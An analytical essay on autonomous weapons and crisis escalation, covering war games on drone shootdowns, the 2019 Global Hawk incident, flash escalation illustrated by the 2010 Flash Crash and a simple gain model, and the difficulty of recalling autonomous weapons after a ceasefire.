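Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether having a crew aboard changes the response to a shootdown. He recruited 28 people with American military experience and divided them at random into seven teams, each playing the staff of an air operations centre. All the teams read that Katunia, a fictional country in a border dispute with an American ally, had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over the ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator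 drone, and the other three read that it was an MC-12 whose four crew members had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four teams that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, random assignment would have produced this split only one time in 35. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill and agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the teams that had lost a crew planned to send forces into Katunia to bring back the bodies, though they knew this could widen the conflict.

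The drone teams still worried about looking weak after the loss and proposed fighter escorts, threats of sanctions or a show of force. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario, offering five possible responses ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

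The war game's players were all American, and in a real crisis civilians would make the final decision. It also tested responses to the loss of a remotely piloted aircraft, not to an attack by an autonomous one. Using drones may also have a drawback, since Lin-Greenberg found in a separate war game that adversaries may be more willing to shoot at them when they expect little retaliation.

### The Global Hawk over the Strait of Hormuz

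The best-known real case came on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone that cost about $130 million. Relations between the two countries had worsened since Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump gave the same reason, saying "We had nobody in" it and that a crew would have made a big difference. He said he had cancelled retaliatory air strikes after learning that about 150 Iranians might die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

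The case supports Lin-Greenberg's findings only weakly, because Trump had initially approved the strikes. Losing a crew also does not always lead to an attack. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, President Richard Nixon sent a large naval force to the area but did not bomb North Korea.

Iran also sent a signal by showing restraint. An Iranian general, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people on board had been flying near the drone and his forces had chosen not to shoot it down. Trump publicly said he appreciated this. The gesture worked because both governments assumed that an Iranian officer could have fired at either aircraft and had chosen the uncrewed one.

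An autonomous missile battery might have spared the P-8 and the 35 people aboard too, perhaps because of a rule against attacking crewed aircraft. But Washington would have learned only what setting someone had chosen earlier, not what Tehran wanted that day. The battery might also have held fire because of a fault. When a patrol boat in the strait lets an armed craft pass at 5.2 miles, the neighbour cannot take this as a friendly gesture, because the boat would have done the same on any other day.

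Fixed rules can still reassure an adversary. A neighbour that knows about the five-mile line can keep its boats safe more easily than one that depends on the temper of a young captain. But it can also test the line, sending boats to 5.1 miles every day until convoys have to slow down, without fear that somebody will lose patience. If the ministers want to show goodwill, they would have to withdraw some of their own boats, because nobody outside can see a lower readiness to fire.

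### An order or a malfunction

On the day of the 2019 shootdown, Trump said he found it hard to believe that Iran had acted deliberately and suggested that a general had made a mistake. Iran insisted that it had meant to shoot. Trump's wrong guess may have helped, because it gave him a reason not to strike at once.

The same doubt arose in September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. The Polish government called this a deliberate attack, Trump said it could have been a mistake, and Belarus said that jamming had driven the drones off course. People had planned the drones' routes, so investigators could at least compare where they went with where they might have been going. An autonomous weapon could also, without malfunctioning, choose a target that fitted its instructions but that nobody in government wanted hit, and from outside this would look the same as a strike the government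 had ordered.

The right response to an attack depends on its cause. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the American president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Deterrence makes sense against a government that ordered an attack, but it does nothing about a software fault, and the other side would see retaliation for a fault as an unprovoked attack.

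A government could also test an adversary by attacking with an autonomous weapon and blaming the software. A government whose weapon had really failed would therefore be harder to believe. It could hand over logs, but the adversary would have to trust that they were genuine, and experts might need weeks to check them when leaders had only hours to decide. Deliberate warnings also become less clear when a weapon can act without orders.

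### RAND's war game

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which several of these problems appeared together. In the game, a conventional crisis turned into a conflict, and players could choose how much autonomy to give their AI and autonomous systems.

Players used those settings to show resolve and commitment by changing how much freedom their machines had. This resembles the climber who moves closer to the edge, since an adversary facing machines on a more autonomous setting has less reason to expect anyone to pause and reconsider. The danger was real within the game, where the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

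RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits the reasoning about the Berlin garrison. Yet it found that replacing crewed forces with machines may not look like a weaker security commitment. Both findings can be true if allies care mainly about whether the United States has kept useful weapons nearby, while adversaries care mainly about whether an attack would kill Americans.

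Machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A sensor can detect an attack fairly easily, but a targeting program might classify boats heading home with their launchers covered as more armed craft.

One exploratory game can show that something is possible, but not how often it would happen. RAND did not compare the game with otherwise identical ones in which people made every decision, so it cannot separate the effect of automation from the players' habits or the design of the scenario. Its recommendations include running more scenarios.

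*Algorithmic Stability*, from the American research institute CSIS, criticises the literature for relying on illustrative war games of this kind. In early 2023 CSIS ran games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised a nuclear-armed country whose ally was being threatened by a nuclear-armed rival. One group was told how far the rival had adopted AI, and the other was not. Unknown to the players, the organisers had scripted the rival to escalate each round. The two groups' initial responses to the crisis did not differ significantly, and more than 60 per cent of players in each group combined several instruments, such as diplomacy and military measures.

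CSIS's games cannot support its inference that AI does not by itself make crises more dangerous. With 29 players, only a large difference would have been detectable, and because the organisers scripted the rival, no machine made a decision or misread a move. The players' discussions were more informative. Players wanted to send extra surveillance aircraft to see what the rival was doing, but worried that its automated warning systems might mistake the flights for preparations to attack.

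*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply, but the evidence so far supports a more modest view. The British parliamentarians' answers suggest that costs and commitments still affect what people believe when the other side uses machines. Schelling's theory is weaker when a machine has to interpret a signal, because the theory assumes a person on each side trying to guess what the other has in mind.

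### How the public sees autonomous attacks

Recent surveys mostly ask whether people approve of autonomous weapons, and seldom how they would interpret an attack by one. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Rauchleisch, 2026) examined support for military AI in nine countries. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that surveys often find opposition, while experiments in the United States find that support varies with the circumstances. It adds that those experiments often described terrorist targets, which may have raised approval. Such work helps to predict whether voters would let a government use the weapons, but it offers little evidence about whether the people under attack would see a machine's strike as less of an insult than a pilot's.

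Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that states are less likely to escalate after a drone attack because it is less of an affront to their honour. The drones he studied have human operators, so the victim still knows that someone ordered the strike. An autonomous strike might seem less hostile if the victim attributed it to software. It might equally seem more contemptuous if the victim felt that the attacker had not thought its people worth a human decision. Neither guess is a sound basis for policy until researchers test this directly.

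### Force short of war

Wood (2022) argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* that if uncrewed losses and attacks provoke less anger, governments might use autonomous weapons when sending troops would be too dangerous. His main example is Ukraine, which NATO countries wanted to help after the Russian invasion of February 2022. They would not send troops for fear of a war with Russia, so they sent weapons, at much lower risk. He argues that advanced autonomous weapons would let them do nearly as much as troops could, and that a country short of soldiers would benefit from weapons that need few operators.

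Wood also has humanitarian intervention in mind. After American soldiers died in Somalia in 1993, Washington had little appetite for intervening in Rwanda the following year, when the genocide killed at least half a million people. Sending machines instead would have removed that obstacle. Wood answers the fear that easier intervention means more wars by noting that the United States could already conquer several small Caribbean states almost without loss, but does not because other political, economic and moral considerations restrain it.

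The Ukrainian example is persuasive when Ukrainians control the weapons, but in that case the government supplying them is doing what NATO members already did with artillery and missiles, and autonomy adds only convenience. If NATO officers launched the weapons and set their targets, NATO would be attacking Russia, and Russia could treat the attack as war even though the weapons had no crews. A state cannot decide on its own that its use of force falls short of war, because its adversary decides how to respond.

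Rwanda is a harder case than Wood allows. The killers often carried machetes and lived among the people they murdered, so a weapon that searched for armed men would have struggled to tell attackers from people defending their families. Saving people would have required soldiers to guard churches, schools and roads, which machines that only find and strike targets could not have done.

Low-risk force may still change how governments behave, and the Caribbean example does not show otherwise. UNIDIR's *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023) warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky. Lin-Greenberg, who thinks drones are less destabilising than many people feared, told MIT News that drones have made leaders ready to use force in more kinds of situation, but that the resulting confrontations do not necessarily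 escalate. A government may therefore end up in more confrontations, each less likely to become a war, so the total risk of war could rise or fall.

The option is most useful for limited, defensive tasks whose purpose the adversary can easily see, such as uncrewed boats intercepting missiles aimed at merchant ships. In these tasks, a mild reaction to losses gives leaders time, and using the weapon needs to signal little more than that something is being guarded. The option is least useful when a government wants to change an adversary's mind. Cheap drones do not prove resolve to an opponent that can hit back, and if they sink boats that have given way, as in the strait, the opponent has no reason to believe the next offer.

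## Escalation at machine speed

The neighbour's boats in the strait have crews, so its government has some time to decide how to answer an attack. If the neighbour also used autonomous boats, they could return fire within seconds, and the ministers' patrol boats could reply just as quickly, before either government knew a fight had started. Strategists call it flash escalation when automated systems interact to escalate a conflict faster than humans can understand or stop it. A full war that started this way, without any leader choosing it, would be a "flash war".

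### Two systems that have never met

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) measures the danger of an autonomous system by the damage it could do from when it starts to go wrong until a person can correct it. A semi-autonomous weapon stops after each task and waits for approval, so a fault may affect only one engagement. A supervised weapon carries on until somebody notices the problem, works out what to do and gets a command through. A fully autonomous weapon that is out of contact carries on until it finishes its task or runs out of ammunition.

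During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18. Human operators took part in both engagements and failed to prevent them, but they stopped the batteries once they realised what had happened. Scharre thinks a Patriot with nobody able to halt it could have shot down far more friendly aircraft.

He combines this with the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied disasters in nuclear plants and other complicated installations. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where one event sets off the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Everyone who works in a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but an enemy wants the other side's weapons to fail, so it keeps its own software secret, sends false data and looks for predictable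 behaviour to exploit. Each side can test its weapons against a guess at how the other's will behave, but the real systems first interact in a crisis.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argue that armed forces might accept this risk because a weapon that does not have to wait for a radio signal and a human decision has a clear advantage over one that does. Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare, but conceded that it might have to reconsider if a rival delegated more. If each side fears being slower, people may end up with only general oversight.

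Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones close to each other in a severe political crisis. The software on each side has a split second to determine whether a movement is the start of an attack, and waiting may mean losing the whole swarm. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could make one swarm fire. Only that first judgement has to be wrong, because the other swarm is then really under attack and both sides' sensors report the situation correctly.

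During the Cold War, people had time to catch such errors. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it absurd that Washington would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had time to consider what an American government might plausibly want because missiles from the United States would take up to half an hour to arrive. People would have no time for such reasoning if two swarms were a few hundred metres apart.

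A fast exchange also takes control away from the people who launched the weapons. While it lasts, what the patrol boats do depends on the neighbour's software instead of on anybody's reasons. The boats would behave differently if the neighbour's engineers had chosen another setting, but they would carry on as before if the ministers changed their minds halfway through.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

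Both papers cite a similar event in the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a joint report that autumn, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprinted its summary.

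Markets were already nervous that day about government debt in Europe. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that kept its sales at 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took. The program sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes. Some months earlier, the same company had made a sale at least as large, partly by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

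High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long, were among the first buyers. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they began selling what they had bought. Their trading raised the total volume, and because the program's rule depended on volume, the program sold even faster. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.

By then there were few other buyers, and the high-frequency traders' computers started passing the same contracts back and forth, which the report compares to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by another 1.7 per cent. Duffy (2010), chairman of the company that runs the exchange, described in Senate testimony a final drop of more than 1 per cent in about half a second.

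At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, calculate that the price had fallen 5.1 per cent since 2:32 and that it rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. The fund's program, whose selling had set off the fall, kept selling until about 2:51, after the price had begun to recover.

Trading stopped automatically, without anyone at the exchange deciding to stop it at that moment. In the *Journal of Finance* version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues explain that a safeguard halts trading when a chain of orders would push the price outside a range the exchange has set in advance. For the E-mini, the range was six points either way and the pause was five seconds. During a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. Five seconds was long enough for new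 buyers' orders to arrive, though too short for people to hold a meeting.

Individual shares did worse. Many firms' trading systems had stopped automatically, as designed, and staff then had to work out whether the prices were errors or the result of some catastrophe they had not yet heard about. While they checked, hardly anyone was left to buy. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled all these trades.

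Experts have never fully agreed on the cause of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every account that traded the E-mini, found that high-frequency traders did not start it but made it worse. In the journal version, they add that these firms' trading pattern did not change as prices fell, so their ordinary behaviour was enough to worsen the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and a CFTC official called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance that contributed to the crash. Scharre concludes that several causes probably combined. Investigators needed years to reach these conclusions, even with complete records and legal powers over most of the people involved. After a clash in the strait, governments would have far less time and evidence.

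### An exchange in numbers

A simple model with invented numbers shows why speed matters. One side's weapons attack first, and the two sides then respond to each other in turn. Each response is *g* times as large as the attack before it, where *g* is called the gain. A response comes every five seconds, and somebody halts both sides after three minutes, when there have been 36 responses. The last response is *g*³⁶ times the size of the first attack.

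| Gain (*g*) | Size of the last response (first attack = 1) | Total force used, including the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 37 |
| 1.1 | 31 | 330 |
| 1.2 | 709 | 4,248 |

If each side replies with 0.9 times the force it received, the violence falls to about 2 per cent of its starting level, though the two sides together still use ten times the force of the first attack. If each replies with 1.1 times the force it received, the violence grows about 31-fold. Officers setting up the weapons could easily regard both settings as the same policy, "reply in proportion".

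People can also answer each attack with a slightly larger one. If governments with a gain of 1.1 responded once a day, the same 36 responses would take five weeks, and on any of those days a minister could ask where the fighting was heading. Machines can be more dangerous than people without being more aggressive, because they can fit more responses into the time before anyone reconsiders. Halting the machines' exchange after one minute would leave the violence at about three times its starting level.

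The two sides are unlikely to have the same gain, and escalation depends on the product of the two gains. If the admiral's engineers test the patrol boats and find that they always reply with 10 per cent less force than they received, a gain of 0.9, they might reasonably conclude that the boats calm things down. But if the neighbour's boats have a gain of 1.3, each full round of two responses multiplies the violence by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, and after three minutes it is about 17 times its starting level. The engineers could not have discovered this without the neighbour's software.

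Altmann and Sauer mention a harmless case from online bookselling. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed, worked out the rules. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, while the other set its price about 27 per cent above the first seller's. Both rules made some commercial sense, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent every round, until one of the sellers stepped in before anyone had bought the book.

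Unlike a price rise, escalation is limited by the number of weapons available. Suppose each side has 200 drones within reach, the first attack uses ten, and the gain is 1.1. Both sides then run out within a minute and a half. No single attack uses more than about 42 drones, so the 31-fold growth never happens. A person who arrives after three minutes is too late to halt the exchange, because all 400 drones have been used.

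Distance slows the exchange too. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes four minutes to cover ten kilometres. If each side's software replies only after a hit, the first reply comes after the three minutes are over. Distance helps less if the software replies as soon as it detects a launch, because both sides may then launch several waves before the first one lands.

The exchange also stops growing when the weapons have attacked everything within range. Somebody has to send more boats or authorize new targets to continue it, and by then people know what has happened. These limits suggest that a flash exchange would usually be local and over within minutes.

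A short clash between autonomous weapons could be politically serious, because sinking one crewed ship or blinding one early-warning radar could matter more than the loss of 400 drones. Ministers on both sides would then have to respond, at human speed, to a fight that neither had ordered.

### How far the market comparison holds

The fund's selling program resembles an autonomous weapon. It followed its instructions exactly but defeated their purpose of protecting the fund from a falling market. The people who wrote the instructions had not imagined the conditions in which the program would run, and competing firms do not show each other their algorithms. As the price fell, human supervisors were much like the inattentive driver in Scharre's image of a speeding self-driving car, who has a steering wheel but no time to use it.

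The comparison also fails in other ways. Computers could trade the same contracts thousands of times, but nobody can fire the same missile twice, so a battle lacks the endless supply that sustained the hot-potato trading. Share prices also recovered because investors with their own view of what the companies were worth bought shares once they had time to look. Nothing similar returns a battle to where it started, because the deaths and damage change what each side wants.

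The stock market also had an authority over everyone in it. The exchange could stop all trading in the E-mini at once, and the exchanges together could cancel 20,000 trades afterwards. Scharre writes that in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Trading in individual shares suggests that separate, uncoordinated pauses are a poor substitute for a central halt. Armed forces would face a different problem from the firms, because a side that held fire alone might be shot at. Whether they could build circuit breakers of their own depends on the limits they set before launch.

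War therefore has stronger natural limits than a market, because ammunition runs out and forces take time to cover distance, but its artificial limits are weaker. The Flash Crash is good evidence that automated rivals can interact in ways none of their designers intended, but poor evidence of how large a military version would be.

### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics question whether armed forces would ever let their weapons interact like this. The political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out both sides of the debate in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which deals mainly with nuclear weapons. He finds that many warnings assume governments will behave foolishly. Armed forces want their weapons to work, test them strictly and like to have full control over them. An officer who expected two swarms to trigger each other would have good reason not to send one near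 the other.

Automation can also give people time. Horowitz suggests that software which recognised a missile launch sooner would leave leaders more minutes to consider their response.

These arguments are strong for nuclear weapons, where a mistake could be final. They are weaker for cheap drones because, as Horowitz himself notes, trust matters much more for systems that can launch nuclear weapons than for ordinary ones. Testing would not reveal the problem, because every weapon may work properly in a flash exchange. The interest in control still applies to drones. A navy that does not want an unplanned war can give its boats a low gain, accept that it will sometimes lose a boat without replying, and still defend its convoys.

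Whether a force can safely wait before firing depends on how vulnerable it is. Horowitz argues that nuclear powers will take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are that enough of their weapons would survive a first attack for them to retaliate. The swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe are more vulnerable, since a swarm that waits may lose its weapons before it can fire them. In both accounts, forces are most likely to let machines shoot first where waiting would be fatal. The ministers could therefore reduce the danger without changing the software, by keeping more boats out of the neighbour's reach so that losing a few would not be decisive.

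Horowitz also expects the risk to change over time. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it too much. After some disappointments they trust it too little, and with experience their trust comes to match what it can do. He considers the early, overconfident period the most dangerous. This pattern is plausible for a system that looks for missile launches, because its operators can compare its reports with what happened. Operators learn less from experience about how their weapons interact with an enemy's, because exercises cannot include the enemy's real software and the enemy may change it before the next encounter.

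The fear of flash escalation might do harm even if no flash escalation occurs. Leaders who expect to lose a conventional war within hours may decide in advance to launch nuclear weapons on the first warning, or may give junior commanders authority to fire them. Horowitz lists this danger but doubts that it is large. He argues that nuclear powers already plan for rapid conventional defeat, so their plans allow for leaders who have little time. He adds that this is less reassuring where nuclear and conventional forces share communications.

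In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, RAND researchers describe possible pathways from AI to war but do not think people should worry much about them. That fits the historical record, in which wars seldom begin by accident.

The RAND research was about a big war, however, and a political objective can fail long before one starts. In the strait, a two-minute exchange that killed nobody could still lead the neighbour to leave the talks.

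The evidence is thin on both sides. CSIS includes "flash wars" among the dangers that writers on military AI predict but have not tested. RAND's 2020 war game is only a single game. The gain model above is also weak evidence, because it shows what follows if *g* is 1.1 but not whether *g* is 1.1. Horowitz writes that there is not yet empirical evidence to decide between the optimists and the pessimists about AI in nuclear forces.

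### Where machines would meet first

Missile defence is already automatic on many ships, since a missile flying faster than sound leaves a crew only seconds to react. But a gun that destroys an incoming missile hurts nobody on the other side, so its gain in the model is zero, and it cannot keep an exchange going however fast it fires. The danger begins when the defending system also fires at whatever launched the missile. Altmann and Sauer note that some automatic systems already target the source of incoming fire. If that source is a launcher on the neighbour's mainland, an automatic reply breaks a restraint ministers imposed for political reasons, before anyone in the ministry has heard about the missile.

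Neither of the limits that slow a battle applies to cyber operations, since an attack through a network can cross the world in a moment and uses no ammunition. An automatic exchange of cyber attacks could therefore last longer than one between drones. But it would have to start with an automatic counterattack, and most automated defences only block traffic or shut down a machine, which again gives a gain of zero. Victims also often fail to notice an intrusion or do not know who is behind it. A program that retaliated at once would sometimes hit the wrong country, and a third party could cause this deliberately by leaving a false trail.

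The argument about escalation at machine speed applies most closely to swarms at close range, because the drones can reach each other within seconds, each side gains by firing first, and both use software that the other has never seen. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones that made decisions collectively and adjusted their own formation. Drones of this size can carry only a few hundred grams each, so an exchange between two swarms would probably destroy little apart from the swarms. Altmann and Sauer worry more that such drones could reach other targets, including antennas, sensors and the command systems of nuclear forces.

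Their argument applies only when both sides have such weapons. A swarm may do terrible harm quickly to an enemy with rifles and human pilots, but that enemy replies at human speed. The neighbour's crewed speedboats could not have started a flash exchange with the admiral's drones, and what went wrong there took from Monday to Wednesday.

### The record up to late 2026

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of flash escalation between fielded weapons. Ships have carried guns with automatic modes for decades, often close to hostile forces, without any publicly known incident in which opposing machines exchanged fire on their own. This supports the sceptics, at least for defensive weapons that stay on their ships and fire only at what comes towards them.

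It offers less evidence about weapons that search for targets, which are new. In the cases reported from Ukraine, autonomous drones attacked soldiers and propane tanks, targets that could not respond automatically. Both armies have drones with some ability to find their own targets, but they use them mostly against people, vehicles and buildings. Two swarms programmed to defend themselves could respond to each other automatically, but there is no public record of such an encounter.

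An incident from 2003 comes closer, although both sides were American. The day after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, another Patriot's radar locked onto an F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, and nobody died. According to Scharre, Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. A machine's mistake led to a real attack very quickly, but a human pilot carried it out, the battery did not shoot back, and the two crews could find out afterwards what had happened.

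That would be much harder for enemies. In a flash exchange, nearly every entry in each side's logs would show its weapons returning fire, and the first shot might have come from software that misclassified sunlight as a rocket. Each government could honestly tell the public that the other had attacked first. The exchange might therefore be recorded as an ordinary enemy attack.

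## Ceasefires, recall and outdated orders

A ceasefire changes the reasons for using force without changing the scene in front of a weapon. An enemy destroyer that was a target on Tuesday is off limits on Wednesday, though its hull, radar and course are the same. A weapon's sensors may be able to distinguish a destroyer from a ferry on both days, but they can't detect that two governments have agreed to stop fighting.

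The tracking condition is harder to meet during de-escalation of this kind than during any other change of policy. Before a launch, engineers can enter the limits that ministers know they want, but not the date of a ceasefire that diplomats have not yet negotiated. A ceasefire also reverses the instructions for almost every target at once, so nearly every attack by a weapon that has not received the new orders is a mistake. When the neighbour gave up its blockade of the strait on Wednesday, the drones had been operating for two days on settings that ran until Friday.

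### Fighting on after the peace

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys calls this the "Battle of New Orleans" problem. On 8 January 1815, British troops attacked an American force under Andrew Jackson outside New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men. Neither army knew that diplomats in Ghent had signed a peace treaty 15 days earlier.

Leys describes the battle as taking place in peacetime, which is not quite right. The treaty ended hostilities only once both governments had ratified it, and Washington did not do so until February. To allow for slow news, the treaty also required each side to return any ship it captured off the North American coast more than 12 days after ratification, with limits of up to 120 days for the most distant seas. Yet on 30 June 1815, after the longest limit had passed, the American warship *Peacock* met a small British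 vessel, the *Nautilus*, near Java. The British commander said that the war was over. The American captain suspected a trick, ordered him to lower his flag, and opened fire when he refused.

Leys's modern example is a weapon like the American CAPTOR mine, which lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them. Such a launcher in a shipping lane might lose contact with its headquarters, miss the announcement of a ceasefire and attack the next enemy warship that passed.

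In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines a conflict in which the United States and China fight in the South China Sea and destroy much of each other's satellite communications. Before the links fail, Washington sends out a few stealthy autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese naval ship they meet. Two weeks later the United Nations arranges a ceasefire, and during the talks one of the submersibles sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit they cannot recall the others until they rebuild their satellite network, and China breaks off the talks.

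The officials in this story are honest and want peace, but they cannot promise safety, and in Schelling's account bargaining by force depends on that promise. Leys contrasts the submersibles with the Japanese soldiers who fought on in the Pacific islands after 1945. He considers those men essentially harmless, so they did not make Japan's surrender less believable. Hiroo Onoda and his companions did kill about 30 people on the Philippine island of Lubang over nearly three decades, but riflemen on an island could not restart a war, whereas a submersible that sinks cruisers might.

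### Why a recall may not arrive

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier, kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang after the Second World War ended. Aircraft dropped leaflets saying that the war was over, but he took them for forgeries. He surrendered in 1974, after his former commanding officer travelled to Lubang and read him the order in person. An autonomous weapon therefore has to be able to receive a recall and check that it is genuine.

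Recalling a weapon or getting a ceasefire order to it is hardest where armed forces most want autonomy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called CODE to let groups of drones work together where an enemy has blocked satellite navigation and communications. Autonomy also reduces traffic on crowded radio links, and commanders may cut a weapon off from radio to protect it from hacking. In each case, the reason for wanting autonomy can also keep a ceasefire order from reaching the weapon.

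A dedicated recall channel helps, but the enemy can attack it too, and the consequences depend on what the weapon does when it receives no signal.

| Design | If the enemy blocks the channel | If the enemy forges a message |
|---|---|---|
| Attack until told to stop | The weapon fights on, even after a ceasefire | The enemy can disarm it during the war |
| Attack only while confirmations keep arriving | The enemy can disarm it during the war | Someone who wants the war to continue can keep it fighting |

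Forgery is easier to prevent than jamming. A headquarters can sign its messages with a secret digital key, while the weapon carries only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. An enemy who captured the weapon therefore could not forge a valid recall. Numbering the messages lets the weapon reject a recording of an old recall. These measures do not help against jamming, because a receiver that picks up only noise cannot detect whether headquarters has sent a message.

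One of two safeguards Leys proposes is a switch that signals to the weapon whether the war is still on. Steering a submersible remotely requires a good communications link, but an order to hold fire is a short message that a transmitter can repeat for hours. Leys suggests very-low-frequency radio, which carries little information but works without satellites. After receiving a message that the war had ended, the submersible would attack only in response to an immediate threat.

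The submersible could receive messages over the link but could not report back, as Leys hopes it could, because very-low-frequency transmitters need enormous antennas on land. The admiral could therefore tell the ministers that the recall had gone out but not how many submersibles had received it, which they would need to know before promising the other side safety.

Leys's other safeguard is an "auto-off" for weapons with no communications link. If a set time, perhaps 72 hours, passes without confirmation that the war continues, the weapon stops hunting and only defends itself. An enemy could exploit this by jamming for three days. Leys accepts that risk because a wrongful attack may break the law and restart the war, which is worse than missing an opportunity to attack. This is sensible for a submersible hunting in a shipping lane. It is less clear for patrol boats guarding merchant sailors,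 who would depend on the boats' defensive setting being broad enough to protect others.

Leys also replies to the objection that an enemy might hack the switch, arguing that protecting it differs only in degree from protecting the launch codes that a government sends to its nuclear submarines. The comparison overlooks that an enemy has far more reason to forge an order that makes the other side's weapons hold fire than one that launches nuclear missiles at itself.

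When a ceasefire begins, an enemy that spent months jamming a drone's receiver wants the recall order to get through, and the two governments can agree to switch off their jammers at the deadline. But they cannot repair destroyed satellites that quickly, and the recall may also fail if jamming crews have not heard about the deadline or if a militia that opposes the peace has its own jammers.

### How quickly orders go out of date

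The longer a weapon is out of contact, the more likely its orders are to be out of date. In a simple model, its government changes the relevant guidance at random moments, on average *r* times an hour, and the weapon is out of contact for *T* hours. If that time is divided into *n* short slices, the chance of a change in any one slice is about *rT*/*n*, so the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − *rT*/*n*)^*n*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches *e*^(−*rT*), where *e* is about 2.718. The chance that the orders are out of date by the end is therefore 1 − *e*^(−*rT*).

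With one change every 12 hours on average, *r* is 1/12, and the results are as follows.

| Time unattended | Chance that the orders are out of date |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4% |
| 2 hours | 15% |
| 6 hours | 39% |
| 12 hours | 63% |
| 24 hours | 86% |
| 72 hours | 99.8% |

To keep the chance below 5 per cent, the weapon could run for no more than about 37 minutes without an update. Most small battery-powered drones cannot fly much longer than that, so at present their short battery life limits the problem more reliably than any recall system. Submersibles, mines and large loitering munitions have no such limit.

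The risk of outdated orders depends on which changes in guidance affect the weapon. Most new guidance concerns other units or places. If only one change in ten affected the weapon, the chance that its orders were outdated after a day would fall from 86 to 18 per cent. If only a ceasefire mattered, and one came every 60 days on average, the chance of one coming before Leys's 72-hour timer ran out would be about 5 per cent.

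Outdated orders also do no damage until the weapon finds something to attack. Suppose a one-way drone meets a target once every 12 hours on average, and its guidance changes equally often. The chance that both happen within a day is 0.865 × 0.865, or about 75 per cent. The change comes first in half of those cases, so the chance that the drone attacks under outdated orders within a day is about 37 per cent.

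The model's most worrying result is that outdated orders can make a whole fleet go wrong at once. If each of 200 drones has an independent 4 per cent chance of malfunctioning, about eight will probably fail, and the chance of all 200 failing together is practically zero. If every drone works but all share one set of orders with a 4 per cent chance of being out of date, the average number acting wrongly is still eight, but the actual number will be either none or all 200. A government can explain eight stray drones as malfunctions, but 200 attacks after a deadline would look deliberate.

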